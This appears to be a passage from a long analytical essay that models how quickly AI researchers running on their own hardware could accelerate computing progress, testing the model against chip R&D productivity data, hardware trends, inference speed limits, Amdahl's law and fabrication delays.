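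The same method works for a more pessimistic forecast. Suppose that with human engineers computing speed would double every two years for a decade, stagnate for the next decade, double every four years for two more decades, and then stop increasing for good at 1,024 times its starting level. Human engineers would take 40 years to reach that level. AI researchers who upgraded at each doubling would reach it in less than four and a half years: 3.9 years for the first decade's progress, about four months for the stagnation and about three months for the rest.

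A gradual slowdown gives much the same result. Suppose that speed follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 1,000, doubling every two years at first and flattening as it nears the ceiling. Human researchers would reach half of the ceiling after 20 years and 99% of it after 33. AI researchers who upgraded continuously would reach both levels after about 2.9 years, six days apart, so the slowdown would look like an abrupt stop to an outside observer.

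### The timing of a finite number of doublings

Because some ceiling almost certainly exists, the useful question is when a given number of doublings would be complete. In the stepwise version, the first n doublings take T + T/2 + T/4 + ... + T/2^(n−1) physical years, which adds up to:

2T(1 − 2^(−n))

The time left until the singularity after n doublings is therefore 2T/2^n. If T is two years, about a day and a half remains after ten doublings, or about 25 hours in the continuous version. All later doublings happen in that time, so a ceiling at a billion times human speed would be reached within a day and a half of a ceiling at a thousand times.

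Sandberg compares the infinities in growth models to those in Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, where an infinity marks the limits of a theory that works well elsewhere. By the same reasoning, the last day and a half is the least reliable part of the countdown.

Errors in estimating the later doublings add little delay. If the eleventh doubling takes ten times as long as expected, the delay is about six days, whereas an extra year on the first doubling delays everything after it by a year.

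## Does computing speed double per year of research?

In November 1996, Hanson asked why computing power should double every two subjective years. William Kitchen, another member of the Extropians list, gave two reasons to doubt that it would.

Kitchen pointed out that the subjective version of Moore's law holds the designers constant while their computers improve. But chip designers already worked with better tools every year, including circuit simulators, thermal analysis and programs that lay out the wiring, and each new generation of chips improved those tools again. The number of designers had also grown considerably over the previous few decades. Kitchen therefore expected AI designers to produce a curve much like the existing one, "possibly with a shorter, but still constant" doubling time. Two weeks later the programmer Hal Finney similarly argued on the list that the feedback loop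 was already running and was why progress was exponential.

Both points cast doubt on P1, the premise that computing speed doubles after a fixed amount of research time. If the trend stayed steady only because more people worked on computing speed with better tools, each doubling took more research than the last.

### Using computers and running on them

Yudkowsky answered twelve years later in *Sustained Strong Recursion* by distinguishing engineers who use computers from engineers who run on them. To support the distinction, he imagined changing the computers on the engineers' desks without changing what the engineers knew. He guessed that with machines from ten years ahead, Intel's engineers in 2008 would have taken seventeen months per doubling instead of eighteen, and that with machines from 1998 they would have needed about nineteen. If progress really depended on the engineers' computers,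 the future machines might have cut the doubling time to something like 1.8 months.

These numbers are guesses. Yudkowsky assumed that Intel spent much less on computing than on salaries and factories, and he invited anyone from the company to correct him.

One reader objected that nobody could simulate modern chips on old machines. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would use clusters of old machines, at a small extra cost. Jed, who had worked in process engineering at Intel for two years, agreed with the reader. He explained that a chip's slowest signal paths limit its speed, and that engineers find those paths with physical simulations. Better simulations let them leave smaller safety margins. He said a cluster could not generally replace faster processors, because software that runs well on many processors at once is hard to write and even harder to change.

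Jed guessed that with computers from ten years ahead, Intel would finish a design cycle hundreds of times faster. He conservatively assumed that these computers would not speed up the development of manufacturing processes, which determine how many transistors fit on a chip, because that work takes a lot of physical experimentation. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not known how heavily Intel depended on simulating the physics of its chips.

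The evidence about tools therefore consists of an outsider's guess and an insider's rough estimate, and the two disagree enormously about design work. The evidence about the number of researchers is much better.

### Eighteen times the research effort

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured how much research it took to keep Moore's law going. They divided the total research and development (R&D) spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers by the average wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

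Between 1971 and 2014 this number rose 18-fold, or about 6.8% a year, so Kitchen was right that the workforce was growing. Chip density kept growing at about 35% a year, the continuous rate that corresponds to doubling every two years. Since 18 times the effort produced the same rate of progress, research productivity had fallen by a factor of 18.

The factor depends on which spending is counted. Using each firm's patents to estimate the share of its budget spent on semiconductors gives an 8-fold rise in effort. A broader count gives a 26-fold rise. Intel's effort rose nearly 350-fold, partly because Intel was tiny in 1971. Bloom and colleagues assumed that density grew steadily to the end of the period, so any slowdown in Moore's law would mean that productivity fell further than they estimated.

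The blog Nintil reanalyzed the data because Intel accounts for so much of the total and might have become inefficient. Between 1996 and 2015, Intel's R&D spending rose 6.7-fold, while its rival AMD's rose only 2.4-fold, yet AMD later improved its processors faster. When Nintil counted only the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC and the firms that supply manufacturing equipment, research effort still rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015. The lowest estimate by Bloom and colleagues is a rise of about the same size, but over 43 years. Nintil's figure also implies a faster rise in difficulty than their main estimate does.

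Another possibility is that chip companies moved their research to other goals, such as saving energy. The economist Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, grants that this probably explains some of the decline. For it to explain the whole decline, the share of semiconductor research devoted to density would have to have fallen from 100% in 1970 to about 5% in 2015, which he finds hard to believe.

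Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) challenge the general conclusion most directly in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of R&D had risen, but that firms' growth had declined after allowing for growth in their patents. The magazine Asterisk reports that patents per unit of R&D have risen by about 50% since 1977, though with too much variation to be confident of any increase. It attributes the slower growth to markets that reward innovative firms less than they used to.

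This dispute matters a great deal for economic policy but much less for P1, which concerns the research needed per doubling rather than per patent. If chip engineers produce as many patents per dollar as ever but need 18 times the effort for the same growth in density, each patent must contribute less to density. Weak competition also explains disappointing sales better than it explains why each doubling of transistors takes more research, since transistors can be counted directly on the finished chip.

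### Correcting the equation

Economists have a standard equation for research that gets harder as it advances. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of ways to measure it, calls it the Jones law of motion, after the economist Charles Jones, one of Bloom's coauthors. Applied to computing speed S, it is:

dS/dt = k L^a S^(1−b)

L is the amount of research effort per physical year, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent a measures how much faster progress gets with extra effort at any one time, and b measures how quickly the work gets harder as S rises. If b is 0 and a is 1, a fixed amount of effort doubles speed at regular intervals, as P1 requires.

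When a team adds people, a is probably below 1, because they duplicate some of one another's work. But if every member thinks and works twice as fast, the team goes through the same discussions, mistakes and duplicated experiments, and finishes a year's research in six months. Its output per physical year doubles, so a = 1 is reasonable for a pure speed-up, provided that every part of the work speeds up too (P4).

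The historical growth rates give an estimate of b. With a = 1, dividing the equation by S gives speed's growth rate, k L S^(−b). For this rate to stay constant, L has to grow b times as fast as S. Effort grew by about 7% a year and density by about 35%, so b = 7/35 = 0.2, the value Bloom and colleagues report. Each doubling of S therefore needs about 15% more research than the one before (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15).

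Now suppose that AI researchers replace the human workforce and together start with the same research capacity. If their number N stays fixed and each runs at speed S, then L = N × S, and the equation becomes:

dS/dt = k N S^(2−b)

Setting S = 1 at the start and k N = (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35, makes the initial pace equal to a doubling every two years. The time until S becomes infinite is the integral of dS/(0.35 × S^(2−b)) from S = 1 upwards, which comes to:

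2/((1 − b) ln 2) years

This gives 2.9 years with b = 0, the same as the uncorrected equation, and 3.6 years with b = 0.2, so the rising difficulty of chip research delays the singularity by about eight and a half months. The choice among the estimates changes the result little, as the table shows.

| Research effort counted | Rise, 1971–2014 | b | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed beyond the 1971 level (P1) | none | 0 | 2.9 years |
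| Semiconductor share of each firm's R&D | 8-fold | 0.14 | 3.3 years |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 0.2 | 3.6 years |
| Broad count | 26-fold | 0.22 | 3.7 years |
| Intel alone | 347-fold | 0.39 | 4.7 years |

Nintil's figure for TSMC and its suppliers implies a b of about 0.3 and a singularity after 4.1 years.

The singularity disappears only if b is at least 1. When b is 1, each doubling needs twice as much research as the last, and the doublings come at regular intervals. Above 1, they take longer and longer. Historically, b has been far below 1. If it had been 1, research effort would have had to grow as much as chip density did between 1971 and 2014, about three-million-fold.

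A correction of this size affects human researchers far more than AIs. A human workforce of fixed size would take about 43 years instead of 20 to complete ten doublings. The AI workforce's first doubling would take 18 months, and each later one would take about 57% as long as the one before, instead of half as long. It would complete ten doublings in just under 3.6 years, about five days before the singularity.

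These results apply only to chips. Bloom and colleagues estimate b at 3.4 for the US economy, and most of their estimates for crop yields are between 2.5 and 7.2. Research productivity fell quickly in semiconductors because the industry expanded its research so much, not because each improvement made the next one especially hard. At the economy-wide value, faster researchers would still make progress, but each doubling would take longer than the last. The estimate for chips covers about 21 past doublings, so applying it to the next ten is not an extreme extrapolation, but the next ten may not resemble the past.

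### The size of the starting workforce

The correction also changes the meaning of T, the research time per doubling. Today, two years of research by an industry the size of 1971's would achieve much less than two years by an industry making 18 times the effort. The 3.6-year figure is therefore correct only if the AIs begin with the research capacity of the whole present industry. That is a much stronger assumption than that they begin as a few AIs as good as today's researchers.

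If an AI workforce with a tenth of that capacity had to do the work alone, the singularity would come after 36 years instead of 3.6. With ten times the capacity, it would come after about four months.

These two figures are probably too extreme, because they assume that ten times as many researchers do ten times as much research. In a robustness check, Bloom and colleagues set a at 3/4 for the number of researchers. Their estimate of the annual decline in research productivity then drops from 6.8% to 5.1%, because overcrowding accounts for part of the apparent decline. The corresponding b is about 0.15. If speed still counts in full, a workforce the size of today's would reach the singularity after 3.4 years, one a tenth as large after 19 years, and one ten times as large after seven months.

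Duplication of effort therefore makes the speed explosion slightly stronger for a workforce the same size as today's. Adding people has advanced chips less than the raw spending figures suggest, and making researchers faster would not cause the same duplication.

### Faster tools

The correction so far addresses Kitchen's point about the number of designers but not his point about their tools. The measured value of b already includes the benefit of better tools. As Clancy explains, the effort figure counts how many researchers a budget could hire, but companies spend part of that budget on equipment, which improves as technology does. Research productivity fell 18-fold even with better equipment.

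AI researchers would lose some of the benefit that human engineers get from faster computers. If a simulator runs twice as fast, a human engineer waits half as long for each result. An AI engineer running on the same new chips would also think twice as fast, so the wait would take as much subjective time as before.

To include this in the equation, suppose that computers S times as fast would multiply human engineers' progress by S^h, with everything else unchanged. If h is 0, faster computers do not help them, and if h is 1, their progress is proportional to computing speed. AI researchers do not get this benefit on top of their own speed-up, so the exponent in the last equation falls from 2 − b to 2 − b − h. The singularity then comes after 2/((1 − b − h) ln 2) years, and only if b + h is less than 1.

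Yudkowsky's guess implies an h of about 0.01. Ten years of progress at 18 months per doubling makes computers about a hundred times faster, and he thought this would speed up Intel's engineers by only about 6%. With b at 0.2, this would move the singularity from 3.6 to 3.7 years. An h of 0.3 would put it at 5.8 years and an h of 0.5 at 9.6 years. With an h of 0.8 there would be no singularity, and the doubling time would stay constant, as Kitchen expected.

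Jed estimates that h is close to 1 for chip design, but he conservatively assumes that it is 0 for manufacturing processes. Density depends mainly on manufacturing processes, so his comments don't settle the value of h that matters most for Moore's law. If h were 1 for all of the work, progress would depend entirely on the speed of the machines, not on how fast the researchers thought.

This seems to be the more serious challenge to P1. Decades of spending data show that b is small for chips, but nobody in these exchanges measured h. AI researchers could also recover part of the lost benefit by running each simulation on more machines, as far as the software allows.

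### How fast hardware is improving now

The two-year doubling in the standard example is still reasonable for AI chips, though different measures give quite different rates. The research organization Epoch AI (2026) finds that the computing performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, doubling about every 1.7 years (plausible range 1.4 to 2.3). According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips.

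Performance per chip has risen faster, partly because the chips have become more expensive. In constant dollars, Nvidia's recent GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) estimate that performance on calculations with 16-bit numbers doubles every 1.43 years. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* reports slower growth, 36% a year, for machine learning hardware in general. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute part of such differences to the wider range of devices in other studies, some of them seldom used.

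For energy efficiency, *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) finds that the energy per calculation at 16-bit precision fell by about 31% a year from the P100 in 2016 to the B200 in 2024, so the work done per unit of energy doubled about every 1.9 years. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) gives a doubling time of just over two years. Whole supercomputers improve more slowly, gaining 34% a year in performance per watt according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

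The next table applies the corrected equation to each rate. It assumes that an AI researcher's speed follows the given measure and that b is always 0.2, although Bloom and colleagues estimated b only for transistor density. It leaves out the loss of faster tools.

| Measure | Doubling time | Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance, Nvidia data-center chips | 1.4 years | 2.6 years |
| Performance per dollar, AI chips sold | 1.7 years | 3.1 years |
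| Performance per unit of energy, Nvidia chips | 1.9 years | 3.4 years |
| 16-bit performance, machine learning hardware | 2.3 years | 4.1 years |
| Performance per watt, AI supercomputers | 2.4 years | 4.3 years |
| Memory size and bandwidth, Nvidia chips | 3.3 to 3.4 years | about 6 years |

Some popular figures are much higher because they also include gains from using less precise numbers and from buying more chips. *To Store or To Regenerate?* found that energy per calculation fell by 42% a year, instead of 31%, when it used the lowest precision that each chip supports. But designers can't keep halving the number of bits. The performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year, but their hardware costs grew 1.9-fold, so performance per dollar rose by only about 30% a year.

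Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between a chip and its memory, grows the most slowly of the measures in the table. In the 1996 exchange, Eugene Leitl complained that it was "rising hardly at all", and denied that computer power was still doubling every two years. He was too pessimistic about chips, but bandwidth has continued to lag. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that it takes more than twice as long to double as 16-bit performance does. An AI that spends much of its time waiting for data from memory would therefore speed up much more slowly than the advertised performance of its chips.

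## Do faster chips make faster thinkers?

P3 assumes that hardware twice as fast makes each AI researcher think twice as fast. Ordinary programs did speed up roughly in step with hardware until about 2004. Since then, most of the growth in computing power has come from doing more operations at once, which doesn't speed up steps that must be done one after another.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

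A processor's clock rate limits how many steps it can take in a row each second. Between 1984 and 2004, the clock rates of personal computers rose from about 6 million cycles a second to 3.8 billion. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop chips reached about 6 billion, and only in short bursts.

Clock rates levelled off because of heat. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt), to the square of the voltage and to the clock rate. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the effect of shrinking a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor k. Capacitance falls by a factor of k and the square of the voltage by k², while the clock can run k times as fast. Each transistor then uses 1/k² as much power and takes up 1/k² as much area, so a chip full of smaller, faster transistors gets no hotter.

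This stopped working when the voltage could not be lowered any further. At very low voltages, transistors leak too much current even when they are off. If the voltage stays fixed and the clock still speeds up, each transistor uses as much power as before, but k² times as many fit in the same area, so doubling the number of transistors doubles the heat. Intel canceled a planned 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 in 2004, and chip makers began to put several processors on each chip instead.

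In 2013 Yudkowsky said that the equivalent of Moore's law for serial depth, the number of steps a processor can take one after another, had "almost completely broken down". AI chips show the same pattern. Nvidia's P100 ran at up to about 1.5 gigahertz in 2016 and its recent successors run at about 2, so very little of their roughly 200-fold gain in performance over the P100 comes from faster clock speeds.

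Processors are extremely fast compared with neurons, which fire only about a hundred times a second, so Yudkowsky still expected very fast thinking to arrive at some point. But this argument concerns how fast AI researchers might be at the start, and the speed explosion requires them to keep getting faster.

### Amdahl's law

Parallel hardware speeds up a task only as far as the task can be divided. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point in 1967, and the formula now carries his name. If a share p of the original running time can be split evenly among N processors, and the rest cannot be split at all, then:

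speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/N)

Suppose a piece of thinking takes 100 seconds on one processor, and 95 of those seconds can be divided among several processors. Sixteen processors finish it in 5 + 95/16 = 10.9 seconds, which is 9.1 times as fast. With 1,024 processors it takes 5.1 seconds, or 19.6 times as fast. The other 5 seconds of work can't be divided, so the speed-up never passes 20 however many processors are added.

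Suppose that each doubling of computing power in the standard countdown doubles the number of processors instead of their speed. With the same 95% share, ten doublings take 4.8 years instead of just under four, and the researchers end up about 20 times as fast as people instead of 1,024 times. Every later doubling takes at least five weeks, so there is no singularity.

### What limits the speed of a language model

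A language model produces text, including its written reasoning, in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the model normally has to finish one before it can start the next. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, calculated how long each token takes. Meta's Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights (the numbers it learned in training), shows how the calculation works:

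1. The chip reads the weights from memory. At one byte each they take up 70 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 chip reads 3.3 terabytes a second, so this takes about 21 milliseconds and limits one chip to 47 tokens a second.
2. The chip does the arithmetic, about two operations per weight. The H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so this takes only 0.14 milliseconds. It can happen during the reading, so a chip with faster arithmetic and the same memory would produce each token no sooner.
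3. If several chips share the weights, each has less to read, but they have to combine their results after every stage of the calculation. The model has 80 layers with four such exchanges in each, or 320 exchanges per token. Each exchange takes longer when more chips take part.

Erdil's simplest formula gives these results for different numbers of chips:

| Chips | Reading weights (milliseconds) | Exchanging data (milliseconds) | Tokens per second |
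|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2 | 0 | 47 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 0.6 | 168 |
| 16 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 308 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 167 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 12.2 | 82 |

Adding chips beyond about 16 makes the model slower. The last two rows exaggerate the slowdown, because engineers would connect that many chips in a more efficient pattern. But the formula also leaves out some fixed delays. With those included, Erdil estimates that the model's maximum speed is 152 tokens a second, on 24 chips.

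If the delay in each exchange stays the same, the top speed of a large model grows roughly with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth adds only about 26%. To double the speed, engineers would have to halve the exchange delays as well.

Erdil also compared the same model on three generations of Nvidia chips. Its maximum speed was 105 tokens a second on the V100 (released in 2017), 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100 (released in 2022). Peak arithmetic performance rose about eightfold over those five years, while the speed of a single copy rose by 45%. At a fixed cost per token, the model ran about 25% faster with each generation.

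On these chips, then, P3 is false as stated. A weaker version is still enough for a singularity if every generation brings the same percentage gain. For example, if each generation takes 2.5 subjective years of research and makes the researchers 25% faster, the generations take 2.5 calendar years, then 2, then 1.6 and so on, for a total of 12.5 years. The speedup would be slow at first. After four generations and 7.4 years, the researchers would be only 2.4 times as fast as at the start.

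### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

While a chip waits for weights to arrive from memory, most of its arithmetic units are idle. Operators use them by running many copies of the model together, so that the chip reads each weight once and applies it to every copy's current token. By Erdil's formula, an H100 can run about 150 copies this way before the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. The extra copies add very little time in short conversations, but in long ones the chip also has to read each copy's separate record of the conversation, which reduces the advantage.

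Extra speed takes much more hardware. In Erdil's estimates for Llama 3 70B, seven H100s can run 136 copies at 107 tokens a second each, using a smaller model to guess tokens in advance. The highest possible speed with this method is 189 tokens a second, which takes 24 chips for a single copy. Those 24 chips could run about 470 copies at the lower speed, so the 77% gain in speed means running over 99% fewer copies.

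Few customers would pay for that last bit of speed, but some pay a great deal for a moderate increase. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026), in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, report that Anthropic charged six times the standard price for a mode of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times as fast. The mode later slowed to about 1.75 times the standard speed, or roughly 70 tokens a second compared with 40.

Newer chips can serve more users or give each user faster output. According to Xie and colleagues, Nvidia's GB300 system produces 20 times the total output of H100s when each user gets 40 tokens a second, and 100 times the output at 120 tokens a second. An operator who keeps the speed at 40 can therefore serve 20 times as many users. Raising the speed to 120 also sacrifices a much smaller share of total output on the GB300 than on H100s.

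### Measured speeds

On standard services, leading models in 2026 wrote tens of tokens a second. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 for Claude Opus 5, and *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* gives 78.1 for the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. People speak at about three or four tokens a second, so these models write well over ten times as fast as people talk. But a model may need many more tokens for a problem than a person needs words, so this doesn't mean that S is ten. Token speed is more useful for tracking changes in S than for estimating its level.

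The highest speeds for large models come from Cerebras, an American company that makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, ran at 981 tokens a second on this hardware. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis confirmed the figure. It was 23 times the median and 6.7 times the speed of the next-fastest service, which used graphics chips (GPUs) like Nvidia's. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware, up to 14 times its standard speed.

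Whole tasks sped up by less than token generation did. Cerebras (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a sample of legal, financial and engineering tasks 5.6 times as fast as on the standard service, and questions from a difficult academic exam 6.9 times as fast. If token generation was 14 times as fast throughout, Amdahl's law implies that about 12% of the original time on the professional tasks was spent on something other than generating tokens. Even infinitely fast token generation would then have made those tasks less than nine times as fast.

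Reported speeds for one model, gpt-oss-120B, give a rough rate of improvement on specialized chips. SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras delivers blazing speed for OpenAI's new open-model* (2025) reported about 3,000 tokens a second, and a year later Techzine's *Cerebras launches CS-4 for faster AI inference* reported more than 4,400 on the company's newest system. Speed therefore grew about 47% in a year, a rate that would double it every 1.8 years, close to the two-year doubling in the standard example. But both figures come from Cerebras, and two measurements are weak evidence of a trend.

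Top speeds on GPUs have hardly changed, while models have grown. In 2024 the fastest service on Nvidia chips ran Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens a second, according to Erdil. In 2026 the fastest GPU service for the much larger Kimi K2.6 ran at about 146. Some of the improvement in hardware and software therefore went into better models. P3 excludes this gain because it holds the quality of the researchers fixed.

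The world's total capacity to run AI models has grown much faster than any measure of the speed of a single copy on GPUs, partly because more data centers have been built. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* finds that this capacity more than triples each year. It estimates that at the end of 2025 the chips it studied could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on the length of the requests. That would be enough for between 12 million and 500 million copies working at once at 40 tokens a second each. For AI agents, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports growth of 4.6 times in a year.

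### More copies instead of faster ones

If new hardware mostly goes to running more copies, we get a population explosion, as in Solomonoff's model. The research equation from the previous section gives an idea of how this differs from a speed explosion. Its exponent a, for the effect of extra effort, is 1 for faster researchers. For additional human researchers, Bloom and colleagues tried 3/4. That value puts b, the rate at which research gets harder, at about 0.15.

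If every doubling of hardware doubles the number of AI researchers without making them faster, the time to the singularity is 2/((a − b) ln 2) years. That is 4.8 years, compared with 3.4 if the same hardware made each researcher faster instead. If a were 1/2, it would be about 7 years, and if a were 1/4, about 14, because the historical data would then also imply a lower b.

Yudkowsky would probably choose a low value of a for human scientists, because he thinks science scales "ludicrously poorly" with their number. He points out that Intel has not hired twice as many researchers to produce new chips twice as fast, which he takes as a sign that discoveries have to wait for earlier ones.

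Yudkowsky also cites a 1999 chess game between the world champion Garry Kasparov and more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by majority vote. The team played far better than its strongest members could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which weakens the example.

Copies of an AI might cooperate better than people do. The chess team could share ideas only in words, but an AI could pass on a skill or a half-finished analysis by copying it. Yudkowsky suspects that science scales poorly mostly because of human institutions, and that other minds would not necessarily have the same problem.

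Better cooperation can't remove the limit set by steps that each need the result of the one before. The equation assumes that a stays the same however many researchers there are, but Amdahl's law applies to research projects as well as computer programs. If 5% of a year's work consists of such steps, no number of copies can finish it in less than about 18 days. Faster researchers would shorten those steps too, and this is the main advantage lost when P3 fails.

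### Designing for speed

Parallel hardware can still speed up a mind if parts of that mind currently have to take turns on the same processor. *Sustained Strong Recursion* relies on this when it assumes that the uploads do not yet run on a fully parallel machine. If a simulated brain of 100 billion neurons ran on 100 million processors, each processor would handle a thousand neurons in turn. Ten doublings of the number of processors would give every neuron its own and make the simulation about a thousand times as fast, if communication between processors kept up. After that, more processors would not help. Today's language models have much less room for this kind of speed-up, because at their top speed communication between chips already takes up more than half of the time.

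Engineers can also use speculative decoding to get around the rule of one token at a time. A small, fast model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all together in about the time it takes to produce one. The large model keeps the tokens up to the first wrong guess, and the checking method leaves the probabilities of its output unchanged. Erdil estimates that this doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B, from 35 to 71 tokens a second, at a similar cost. But if the large model accepts 80% of guesses, it can produce at most five tokens per check on average, however many the small model proposes.

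Other methods change the model itself. Inception Labs' Mercury 2 refines whole blocks of text at once, and *Fastest AI in 2026* cites independent measurements of 789 to 886 tokens a second. Gwern, in *LLMs can be faster*, imagines shrinking a model many times over and giving it such a large vocabulary that it could write a whole program in a few tokens. These changes support P3 only if the faster model does equally good research.

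GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware avoids this doubt, because Cerebras states that it uses the same weights and numerical precision as the standard service. The speed comes from keeping the weights in 44 gigabytes of memory on the wafer, which can deliver 21 petabytes a second, more than 6,000 times the H100's rate. The model is too large for one wafer, so each wafer holds some of the layers and passes only intermediate results to the next. The drawback is that a wafer has less memory than a single recent GPU package, which has 288 gigabytes, according to Xie and colleagues. The GPU package therefore has room for larger models and more users.

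Speed on GPUs has grown slowly partly because buyers for years preferred total output. Xie and colleagues describe large-scale demand for speed as recent. AI researchers limited by their own thinking speed would have good reason to design chips for speed, so they could probably improve on the 25% gain per generation of Nvidia's chips.

But designers can move the weights onto the wafer only once, and the latest gain came from elsewhere. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026) report in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* that the company's new system doubles the speed for each user by running the same generation of wafer chip at a higher clock rate and with more power. The previous version already needed about 25 kilowatts per wafer and specially chilled water, so further gains of this kind will run into the same heat problem that stopped the clock rates of ordinary processors from rising in 2004.

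## Steps that do not speed up: factories, experiments and people

P4 requires every step of the work to speed up with the researchers, including the manufacture of the chips they design. But a wafer of advanced chips can spend around 80 days in the factory. Researchers who think a thousand times as fast as people would wait about 220 subjective years for it.

### One generation of chips

Companies have traditionally taken 24 to 36 months to develop a chip, according to Design & Reuse's *How Chip Startups Are Changing the Way Chips Are Designed* (2025). The work has several stages:

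1. Design. Engineers describe the chip in code, arrange its circuits and wiring, and run simulations to find mistakes. This happens almost entirely on computers and takes up most of the schedule.
2. Mask-making. Light prints each layer of a chip through a mask, a kind of stencil. In a survey of mask makers cited in Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, it took between 7 and 13 days to make and ship a mask, depending on the generation of chips.
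3. Fabrication. A wafer, the silicon disc from which chips are cut, goes through 600 to 1,000 steps or more. An average factory takes 1 to 1.5 days for each layer that needs a mask, and the best take 0.8 days. Chips of the 28-nanometer generation took about 40 days, and the forecast for the later 7-nanometer generation was 80 to 85 days.
4. Testing and correction. The first version of a chip rarely goes into production, according to SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer From RTL to Silicon*. Each corrected version, or "respin", needs new masks and adds months to the schedule. Synopsys' *Mastering AI Chip Complexity* (2025) reports that at least 58% of application-specific chips needed a respin in 2024.
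5. New plants and machines. In 2025 the chip manufacturer TSMC was starting work on a plant for 1.4-nanometer chips and aimed to begin mass production there in the second half of 2028, roughly three years later, according to SemiWiki's *TSMC’s 2024 Sustainability Report*. Entirely new kinds of machine take far longer. Ord puts the development of a successor to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits, at decades.

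Chip design can speed up with the computers it runs on, but the other stages of making a chip depend on chemical reactions, moving machinery and deliveries. Making the masks and running the chip through the factory once takes about three months. A chip that needs one respin, meaning a corrected design that has to be manufactured again, therefore spends about six months on physical work, even if the plant already exists.

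Synopsys also reports that makers of AI chips now plan a new release every 12 months instead of every 18 to 24. A company can do this even if each chip takes two or three years to develop, provided that several teams work at once. But the speed explosion depends on how soon AI researchers can run on a new chip after finishing its design, and overlapping projects don't shorten that wait.

### A fixed step in every generation

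Suppose that each generation of chips includes f years of physical work, which never gets any shorter, and d years of thinking, which takes half as long whenever the hardware doubles in speed. Counting from n = 0, generation n takes:

f + d/2^n years

The first N doublings then take Nf + 2d(1 − 2^(−N)) years. The thinking never takes more than 2d years in total, but each doubling adds another f years of physical work.

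With f = 0.5 and d = 1.5, as in the earlier example of a six-month factory step, ten doublings take about eight years instead of four. By the fifth doubling, thinking takes five weeks but physical work still takes six months. From then on, speed doubles roughly every six months, which is exponential growth rather than a singularity. Human researchers would double it every two years, so Amdahl's law, applied here to a whole industry, limits the AIs to at most four times the human rate of progress, however fast they think.

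The table shows the effect of other fixed times. In every row, a generation takes two years in total at human speed.

| Fixed time per generation | First three doublings | First ten doublings | Doubling time in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 years | 4 years | approaches zero |
| 5 weeks | 3.6 years | 4.8 years | 5 weeks |
| 3 months | 3.8 years | 6 years | 3 months |
| 6 months | 4.1 years | 8 years | 6 months |
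| 1 year | 4.8 years | 12 years | 1 year |

Human researchers would need six years for three doublings and twenty for ten. A step that takes a fixed time slows the later part of the speed explosion much more than the early part, which is slow anyway. It also has a larger effect than the rising difficulty of research. If each doubling needs 15% more thinking than the last, as the historical data for chips suggest, ten doublings with a six-month fixed step take 8.5 years instead of 8.

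### Ord's argument about generation time

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, generalizes this result. Ord objects that continuous equations such as dy/dt = R(y) treat every improvement as helping immediately, whereas feedback happens in steps. If a microphone picks up a loudspeaker 30 meters away, the volume rises in jumps about a tenth of a second apart, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone. That delay is too short to matter, but a round of AI improvement may take months or years.

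Ord therefore gives each round its own generation time and its own gain in capability. He proves that capability reaches infinity by a definite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, because infinitely many rounds then fit into a finite time.
- The gains add up to an infinite total. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

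If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date, however large the gains are. If the gains have a finite total, capability stays finite even after infinitely many rounds.

Meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, round n takes 1/n units of time and multiplies capability A by 2^A. Capability grows extremely fast, but 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... increases without limit, so there is no singularity. There is a singularity if round n instead takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to capability.

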